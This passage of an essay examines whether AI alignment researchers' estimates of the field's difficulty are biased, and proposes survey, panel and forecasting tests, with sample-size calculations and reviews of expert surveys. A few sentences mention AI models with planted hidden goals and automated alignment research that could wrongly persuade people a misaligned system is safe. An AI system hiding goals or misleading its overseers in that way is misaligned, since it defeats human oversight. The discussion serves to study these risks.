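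The permission is weaker still when other people rely on her estimate. Suppose an agenda starts with an even chance of working, and each setback is twice as likely if it can't work as if it can. After two setbacks, a detached observer gives it a 20 percent chance. The researcher, who waits for a third setback before changing her mind, still says 50 percent. Her confidence may help her keep working. A funder who believes her figure will overestimate the agenda's chances by a factor of 2.5 without getting that benefit, since he isn't doing the research. If he compares several agendas using their researchers' estimates, he will tend to favour the one whose researchers are slowest to change their minds.

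Clifford's own example shows how a belief can harm strangers. A shipowner has doubts about an old ship, talks himself out of them, and sincerely believes the ship is safe when he sends it to sea full of emigrants. It sinks. Clifford held that the owner was guilty of their deaths, and would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely, because he had no right to his belief on the evidence he had. A company is in much the same position if it trains more powerful models because its staff have persuaded themselves that alignment is within reach.

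A researcher can keep her resilience without letting it affect the estimates she gives others. When a funder, regulator or employer asks about the agenda's chances, she can list the setbacks and give the estimate someone outside the project would reach from them, 20 percent in this example, even if she finds it hard to believe.

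## How the bias could be detected, and what existing data show

When a researcher's estimate is higher than an outsider's, the difference may come from bias or from knowledge the outsider lacks. Finding out which requires looking for cases where the two explanations predict different things.

Surveys should also measure how much researchers think extra work would help, not just how likely they think catastrophe is. A survey could ask a researcher how likely alignment is to succeed with the effort she expects, and with twice that effort. The difference is the probability she gives to the part of the intermediate zone where doubling the effort would turn failure into success. Answers of 40 and 45 percent would be unremarkable from someone who knows little about the difficulty. But if she answered 40 and 60 percent, that would amount to about 66 percent per tenfold range of difficulty, more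 than twice what Cotton-Barratt allows someone who doesn't know a problem's scale.

| Test | Correct belief | Self-selection | Motivated reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare people on different agendas | Small differences | Each group favours its own zone | Each group favours its own zone |
| Follow people who change jobs | Belief changes first | Belief changes first | Belief changes afterwards |
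| Assign people to agendas by chance | No shift | No shift | Shift toward the assigned agenda's zone |
| Watch reactions to good and bad news | Full weight to both | Full weight to both, but people whom it convinces leave | Too little weight to both |
| Watch estimates of D as x grows | No change without new evidence | Individuals don't change, but the field's average rises as people come and go | Individuals' estimates rise with x |
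| Vary the order of questions | No effect | No effect | More credence in the zone after a question about the value of one's work |
| Score dated forecasts | Accurate on average | Too hopeful if alignment is very hard, too gloomy if it is easy | Too many forecasts of partial success |

In most of these tests, researchers who have mistaken a planning assumption for a belief would look the same as motivated ones. A survey could check for this mistake by asking half of the respondents which difficulty they plan for before asking how likely they think it is. If that half gives lower probabilities than the other half, some respondents are probably confusing what they plan for with what they believe.

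### How many people a test needs

Suppose the bias shifts one group's average answer by 0.3 standard deviations. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, that is 3.6 points, about as far as each side moved in the debating experiment. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the shift at the usual 5 percent significance level, a study needs

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.3² ≈ 175

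people in each group, or 350 in all. About 10 percent of the AI specialists whom Field (2025) emailed for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* took part. At that rate, a study would have to invite 3,500 alignment researchers, and there may not be that many.

If the same people are surveyed twice and their earlier and later answers have a correlation of 0.8, adjusting for the earlier answers reduces the number of people needed to 63 per group. Running many tests makes a positive result harder to trust. Someone who ran seven independent tests on an unbiased field would have a 30 percent chance of at least one false positive, so she should announce beforehand which result would count as evidence of bias.

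### Comparing people on different agendas

The easiest test is to check whether interpretability researchers, theorists and pause campaigners each think alignment is about as hard as their own methods can handle. Studies of forecasts of human-level AI offer two precedents. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested the common suspicion that experts predict AI will arrive conveniently within their own lifetimes, and found no such pattern. So a plausible accusation of convenient belief can fail when someone checks it. AI Impacts, a research group, later compared groups of forecasters and found that people working on artificial general intelligence tended to expect it sooner than other AI researchers did. But optimists may have joined that field, or working in it may have made people optimistic, and comparing groups can't separate these explanations.

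Field's survey has the same limitation, and it sampled very few safety researchers. The 111 respondents were mostly academics, and rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 to 5. On whether people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, safety researchers averaged 1.29, academics 2.93 and industry staff 2.71. On whether people overstate catastrophic risks, the averages were 1.57, 3.27 and 3.57. The differences are large, but all nine averages for safety researchers are multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship programme where Field ran the survey.

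None of the nine statements is about how much work alignment needs. Someone who disagrees that people can always turn off an AI rejects one reason to think alignment is easy, but may still think alignment is hopeless.

Field also found that 15 percent of those who knew the term "scalable oversight" thought that people can always turn off an AI, compared with 41 percent of the others. The term refers to ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from not knowing the research. That may be true, but people who are already worried about AI are also more likely to read about it.

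Selection can produce large differences in belief even among people whose jobs don't depend on the answer. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that audience members surveyed before a Harvard event gave a median chance of between 40 and 60 percent that AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers gave a median of 5 percent to a similar question. The wording differed slightly and AI had advanced in between, but much of the gap probably comes from who chooses to attend such an event.

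The Forecasting Research Institute found less difference between professions in its monthly Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reported no systematic differences between computer scientists, economists, and people working in industry and policy. But these groups are broad. An interpretability researcher and a decision theorist could both count as computer scientists, and the suspected bias would push their estimates in different directions.

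In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring the value of extra effort. In late 2025 they asked 272 experts about 24 risks, over three rounds in which the experts could see one another's reasons and revise their answers. Each expert estimated severity only for risks within their expertise, first assuming that organisations and governments carry on as they are, and then that they make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. For AI misalignment, the experts estimated that those efforts would cut the chance of a catastrophe within five years by 8 percentage points, to 9 percent.

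The experts therefore thought that a realistic effort would remove almost half of the risk from misalignment. This doesn't make alignment specialists look unusually sure that effort matters, because estimates for other risks fell by similar or larger proportions. The estimated chance of catastrophe fell from 21.5 to 12 percent for dangerous AI capabilities and from 16.6 to 7 percent for competition between AI developers. But if specialists in every field overestimate what effort can do, comparing them with one another won't reveal it. The scenarios also didn't specify how much of the effort was research. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, a much lower threshold than human extinction.

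The same experts also chose their three greatest concerns from all 24 risks, including those outside their expertise. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth as a concern but only twentieth in specialists' severity ratings. Saeri and colleagues have published their data, so someone could check whether experts choose risks in their own field more often than other experts do. Even if they do, they may have chosen their field because those risks already concerned them.

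Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) surveyed about 125 alignment researchers for *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*. They recruited almost all respondents on LessWrong, a forum popular with people worried about AI, and offered to donate $40 to charity for each participant. Respondents generally did not think the field was on track to solve alignment. They considered interpretability and evaluations of AI models the most promising approaches, and theoretical work the least promising.

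Doubt that the field is on track fits the suspected bias, but it also fits the belief that extra work would be useless. The raw data are public, so someone could compare the answers of people who favour different agendas. But with 125 people split into two equal groups, the comparison would reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more.

Berg and his co-authors concluded that the field should pursue more neglected approaches to alignment, which is what their company, AE Studio, does. They were open about this interest and tried to separate the results from their own views, but their conclusion still fits their work as closely as any interpretability researcher's conclusion fits theirs.

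### Following people who change jobs

If people choose work to suit their beliefs, their beliefs should change before they change jobs, whereas at least part of the change should come after they start the new job if motives shape beliefs. Garriga-Alonso fits the first pattern, since he lost his pessimism before he quit his safety job.

A resignation statement alone doesn't show whether a researcher's views changed before or after a job change. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who had previously worked at OpenAI, attracted wide attention that September. Using his case as a test would require knowing what he thought before he joined each company and what he thinks a year after leaving. Former employees may also speak more freely than they could before, which can look like a change of mind.

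A researcher's belief may be motivated even if it changes before their job does. Someone who hopes to work on a pause campaign next year already has a motive to believe that research won't succeed in time. The best test cases are therefore people who have to change jobs for reasons unrelated to how hard alignment is, such as a team whose employer closes its office.

A panel that asks everyone the same questions every few months would record their beliefs before anyone knows who will move. LEAP shows that this is feasible. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers that 264 LEAP experts and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting world events) gave in summer 2025 with their answers nine months later. They rated how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a scale where electricity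 is an 8 and the rise of humans is a 10. About 74 percent stayed within one point of their earlier rating, 15 percent raised it by more than a point, and 11 percent lowered it by more than a point.

Most people changed little, so a shift among those who changed jobs would be easier to notice. But if a tenth of a similarly sized panel of alignment researchers changed agendas in a year, there would be only 26 to study.

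### Assigning people by chance

Randomly assigning people to agendas would separate selection from motives, because their agenda couldn't depend on what they already believed. Nobody can assign careers this way, but a training programme could draw lots when two mentors want the same two students. A funder that scores applications and funds everything above a cutoff could make a similar comparison, because applicants just above the cutoff should be much like those just below, except that they got the money.

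The main difficulty is that people learn from their work. A student who joins an interpretability group and comes to think that interpretability could solve alignment may be swayed by wanting her work to matter, or she may have seen good evidence. It would help to ask her opinion just after she learns her assignment, when she already has a reason to want her agenda to matter but has had no chance to learn from the work, and again after several months. If her beliefs did not shift immediately, they still might later, since the debaters had spent 15 minutes thinking of arguments before their beliefs shifted.

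If a study compared funded and rejected grant applicants, the rejected ones might be those whose views changed. Someone who doesn't get funding could console herself by deciding that the problem was hopeless anyway, which would make the funded applicants look biased by comparison. To tell which group changed, researchers would need everyone's estimates of the problem's difficulty from before the funding decision, and would have to keep in touch with the people who left the field.

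Sample size is a problem here too. A programme that takes 100 students a year and can randomly assign 25 of them would need 14 years to reach a sample of 350, although a good set of earlier answers could reduce that to about five years.

### Reactions to good and bad news

We would expect a researcher with the suspected bias to give too little weight both to evidence that alignment is easy and to evidence that it is hopeless. One can test this by asking her, before an experiment, how each possible result would change her mind.

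Suppose she gives intermediate difficulty a 30 percent chance. A new method for detecting hidden goals is about to undergo a demanding test. She thinks there is a 25 percent chance that it will work almost perfectly, a 25 percent chance that it will fail completely, and a 50 percent chance of a mixed result. Either clear result would lower her 30 percent to 10, and a mixed one would raise it to 50. These answers are consistent, because her average estimate after the test is

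0.25 × 10 + 0.25 × 10 + 0.5 × 50 = 30 percent.

If she actually drops only to 20 percent after a clear result but goes all the way to 50 after a mixed one, her average estimate after the test will be 35 percent. She can expect to grow more confident in intermediate difficulty whatever the truth is. One such test would prove little, since she may have noticed something in the result that she hadn't expected. The same pattern across many researchers and experiments would be harder to explain away, unless the experiments all measured the same thing.

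Dated public estimates provide a few records of this kind. For example, Hubinger lowered his estimate of the danger from training models merely to predict text from 5–10 percent to 1–5 percent. He explained in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that such models had kept behaving like predictors, rather than like agents with goals, as they grew. He had already argued in 2023 that they would, so the good news confirmed what he expected.

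He gave no new figures for the other two dangers he had listed. If those two stayed the same and all three are independent, the midpoints of his ranges imply that the chance of at least one catastrophe fell only from about 37 to 34 percent. That is a reasonable response to good news about the danger he worried about least, but it doesn't show how he would respond to good news about training on long tasks, which he planned to study next. His record would be much more informative if he gave new estimates for all three dangers on dates chosen in advance.

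Dalrymple cut his estimate of extinction risk by far more, from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent. According to Transformer, he found current models more aligned than he had expected and was optimistic about using AI systems to supervise more capable ones. A researcher who mainly wanted to be needed would have resisted that conclusion, but it would have been welcome to anyone whose main wish was to be safe. His estimate is also about extinction, so it doesn't show how likely he thought each level of difficulty was.

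Other people have moved in the opposite direction. Robins (2026), a blogger, writes in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* that a little over a year earlier he had put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 3.38 percent. Averaging such cases would not show whether people respond properly to evidence, because those who publish updates are mostly those who have changed their minds.

One project followed people whether or not they changed their minds. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks in 2023 trying to understand why they disagreed. The worried group, all specialists, lowered their median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 from 25 to 20 percent. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, raised theirs from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. Both groups could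 summarise the other side's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain why they moved so little.

The participants also looked for questions with answers due by 2030 that would change their minds about the risk by 2100. Learning the answer to one of the best questions would close only about 5 percent of the gap between the groups, on average. The questions that mattered most to the worried group tended to be about alignment and alignment research.

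One reader argued that the two sides don't have equal reasons for bias. If the worried specialists are right, they are among the most important people in history, while a superforecaster loses little by raising an estimate from 0.1 to 2 percent. That is a fair point about motives, but the project can't show whether those motives had any effect, because it recruited the specialists for being worried and asked about catastrophe rather than the value of extra work. It may provide a better test in 2030, when most of the questions will have answers and the institute can compare how much people change their estimates with how much they said they would.

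Field tried to change survey respondents' minds by giving each of them one of four passages at random, three of which warned about the dangers of advanced technology. Their answers hardly changed, and Field suggests that people may be defensive about their views. But only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 per passage. By the formula above, comparing two groups of that size would reliably detect only differences of about 0.85 standard deviations or more. Comparing each person's answers before and after reading is more sensitive, but the result is still weak evidence that people resist arguments.

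### Whether estimates of difficulty rise with effort

AI systems now do part of the research, so the available effort, x, may be much larger than people expected a few years ago. The work required, D, should not grow just because more workers are available. Suppose a researcher thought in 2024 that alignment needed twice the effort the field would have, and she now expects the field to have five times the effort she predicted then. Unless she has learned something new about the problem, she should conclude that there will probably be enough. If she still says alignment needs twice the available effort, her estimate of D has risen fivefold.

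Some increase would be reasonable. For the researcher in the first worked example, who spread her credence evenly over six orders of magnitude, the middle estimate rises from one million researcher-years to about three million after the first 10,000 pass without success. People may also have raised their standard for what counts as solving alignment after seeing how capable the systems are becoming.

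Research done by AI may also add less to x than its volume suggests. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that such research could persuade people that a badly misaligned system is safe, even if no AI system is trying to deceive them. Nobody can directly measure whether a very advanced system is aligned, so researchers rely on indirect tests. AI agents built from the same model may make the same mistakes across these tests, and many studies that share a mistake can look like overwhelming evidence. Human researchers share assumptions too, but AI agents can produce far more work for people to check.

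Hubinger had other reasons for thinking that people will still have to work on the hard parts of alignment. He expected automation to be gradual, with researchers still doing much of the work when they reach the hardest problems. He also argued that researchers who haven't worked on those problems won't know what to ask of an automated researcher or how to judge its results. These reasons are convenient for alignment researchers, but he gave them in 2025, so he did not invent them to explain away the growth in AI research that followed.

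This test would require a panel survey that defines D and x, asks about each separately, and follows the same people over time. Following the same people matters because, in the entry model, a rise in x attracts people who had thought the problem too hard and drives away some who now think it easy enough. The field's average estimate of D would then rise even if nobody changed their own estimate.

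### The order of questions and the audience

A survey could ask a random half of its respondents how hard alignment is before they rate the importance of their own work, and ask the other half afterwards. If thinking about the value of their work makes researchers want it to matter, the second group should put more probability on intermediate difficulty.

People also like to give consistent answers. Someone who has just called her work vital may feel she has to describe a problem that her work could solve, even if she doesn't care whether that description is true. A third group could first rate the importance of an unrelated field, such as climate research, which would show whether questions about importance affect later answers in general. Separating these effects would take well over 350 people.

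McLean (2024) asked a question that could have had this effect in *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of interviews with 17 AI safety experts from March 2023 to February 2024. He asked them to imagine that the AI safety community had prevented a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, and to explain how. This meant imagining that alignment was of intermediate difficulty, and Koehler's review suggests that explaining such a possibility can make people believe it more. McLean's list has the probability of catastrophe before this question, which is the safer order, but he didn't randomize the order and he changed the questions over the course of the interviews.

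McLean's interviews show that experts can separate what they think researchers should work on from what they think is likely. Seven of the experts expected the first human-level AI to resemble existing language models, and two of those seven thought researchers should focus on that possibility however likely it was, because they can study such models now. McLean warns that his sample isn't representative. Everyone in it took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, and nobody from MIRI was available.

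The way a survey describes the future can affect the answers as much as the order of its questions. A commenter on titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* argued that the answers were hard to interpret because one of the panel's scenarios already assumed faster AI progress than many forecasters expected. A survey about alignment could have the same problem if it described the field as "close to success" before asking how much work remains.

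Vague wording is another problem. In 2026 the alignment group CaML began running monthly opinion polls, and a panel of 15 alignment researchers answered one of them. One reader said his answers could range from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" depending on how he defined the terms. Polls like these would be a cheap way to test the effect of question order if they attracted enough respondents, but they would first need a precise question about difficulty.

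People may also misreport their beliefs. In the discussion of *Existential risk from AI survey results*, a commenter admitted to giving lower probabilities of transformative AI to people who might be put off by high ones, and noticed this only after two conversations. The commenter felt uneasy about giving honest numbers even in a survey of fellow researchers. According to *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026), experts may instead exaggerate risks to protect their reputations, because people blame them more for failing to foresee a disaster than for overestimating its chance. Comparing anonymous answers with signed ones would show how much the audience affects what people report, but even if the two agreed, respondents' private beliefs could still be biased.

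### Scoring forecasts with dates

Nobody can yet check estimates of how hard alignment is against the true value, but researchers can forecast results that will be known sooner. For example, an interpretability researcher might predict whether her method will find at least 80 percent of the hidden goals that another team plants in next year's models. If she has the suspected bias, she should predict partial successes, which suggest that somewhat more work is needed, more often than they occur, and predict clear successes and clear failures less often than they occur.

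Suppose a researcher gives each of her experiments a 70 percent chance of partial success, but only half of them partly succeed. She would need about 44 independent forecasts to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the error. Collecting that many may take her years, and forecasts about the same model or method wouldn't be independent. She may also know more about her own experiments than about the difficulty of alignment as a whole, so forecasting her experiments well doesn't guarantee that she judges that difficulty well.

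The largest relevant record comes from a 2022 tournament in which 169 specialists and superforecasters predicted events related to threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the 38 questions that had answers so far. Specialists did about as well in their own fields as superforecasters. Individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change, so an alignment researcher's forecasts should have to beat a similar rule.

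Both groups underestimated AI progress. Specialists gave an 8.6 percent chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters gave 2.3 percent. The specialists were closer, but their advantage was in predicting AI capabilities. That helps them estimate how much time is left, and therefore x, but doesn't show that they are better at estimating D.

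The institute also found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and how much long-term risk they expected, so a reader can't use this record to decide which side to trust about AI risk in 2100.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a pattern in the tournament that fits motivated reasoning better. People who strongly believed in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future. Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when there is little danger of being proved wrong. But an honest forecaster who thinks AI will become dangerous only when it surpasses people would also give low figures for the next few years and high ones for 2100.

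Temperament could also explain some of the gap between specialists and superforecasters. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) points out that people who expect more danger from biological catastrophes also tend to expect more from AI and nuclear weapons. Pessimists may be more likely to become specialists in catastrophic risk, and they may never learn from their work that they were too pessimistic. This self-selection would push estimates of difficulty toward hopelessness rather than toward the middle.

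Forecasters still underestimate how fast AI is improving. In LEAP's spring 2026 survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year, the best model would succeed 80 percent of the time on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the AI evaluation organisation METR reported just over three hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Alignment researchers who make the same error will expect to have more time than they do.

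*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) summarises LEAP's next survey, whose format would suit a study of the suspected bias. Experts estimated the chance that, by 2100, an AI catastrophe will kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. Their median was 2 percent if AI progress is slow until 2030 and 10 percent if it is rapid. A panel could answer the same question for a world in which alignment research continues as planned and one in which it doubles. The difference between the two answers would measure how much people think extra research matters. Adding questions about experiments due within a year or two would show whether the people who expect the most from extra research are also the best at predicting what research will find.
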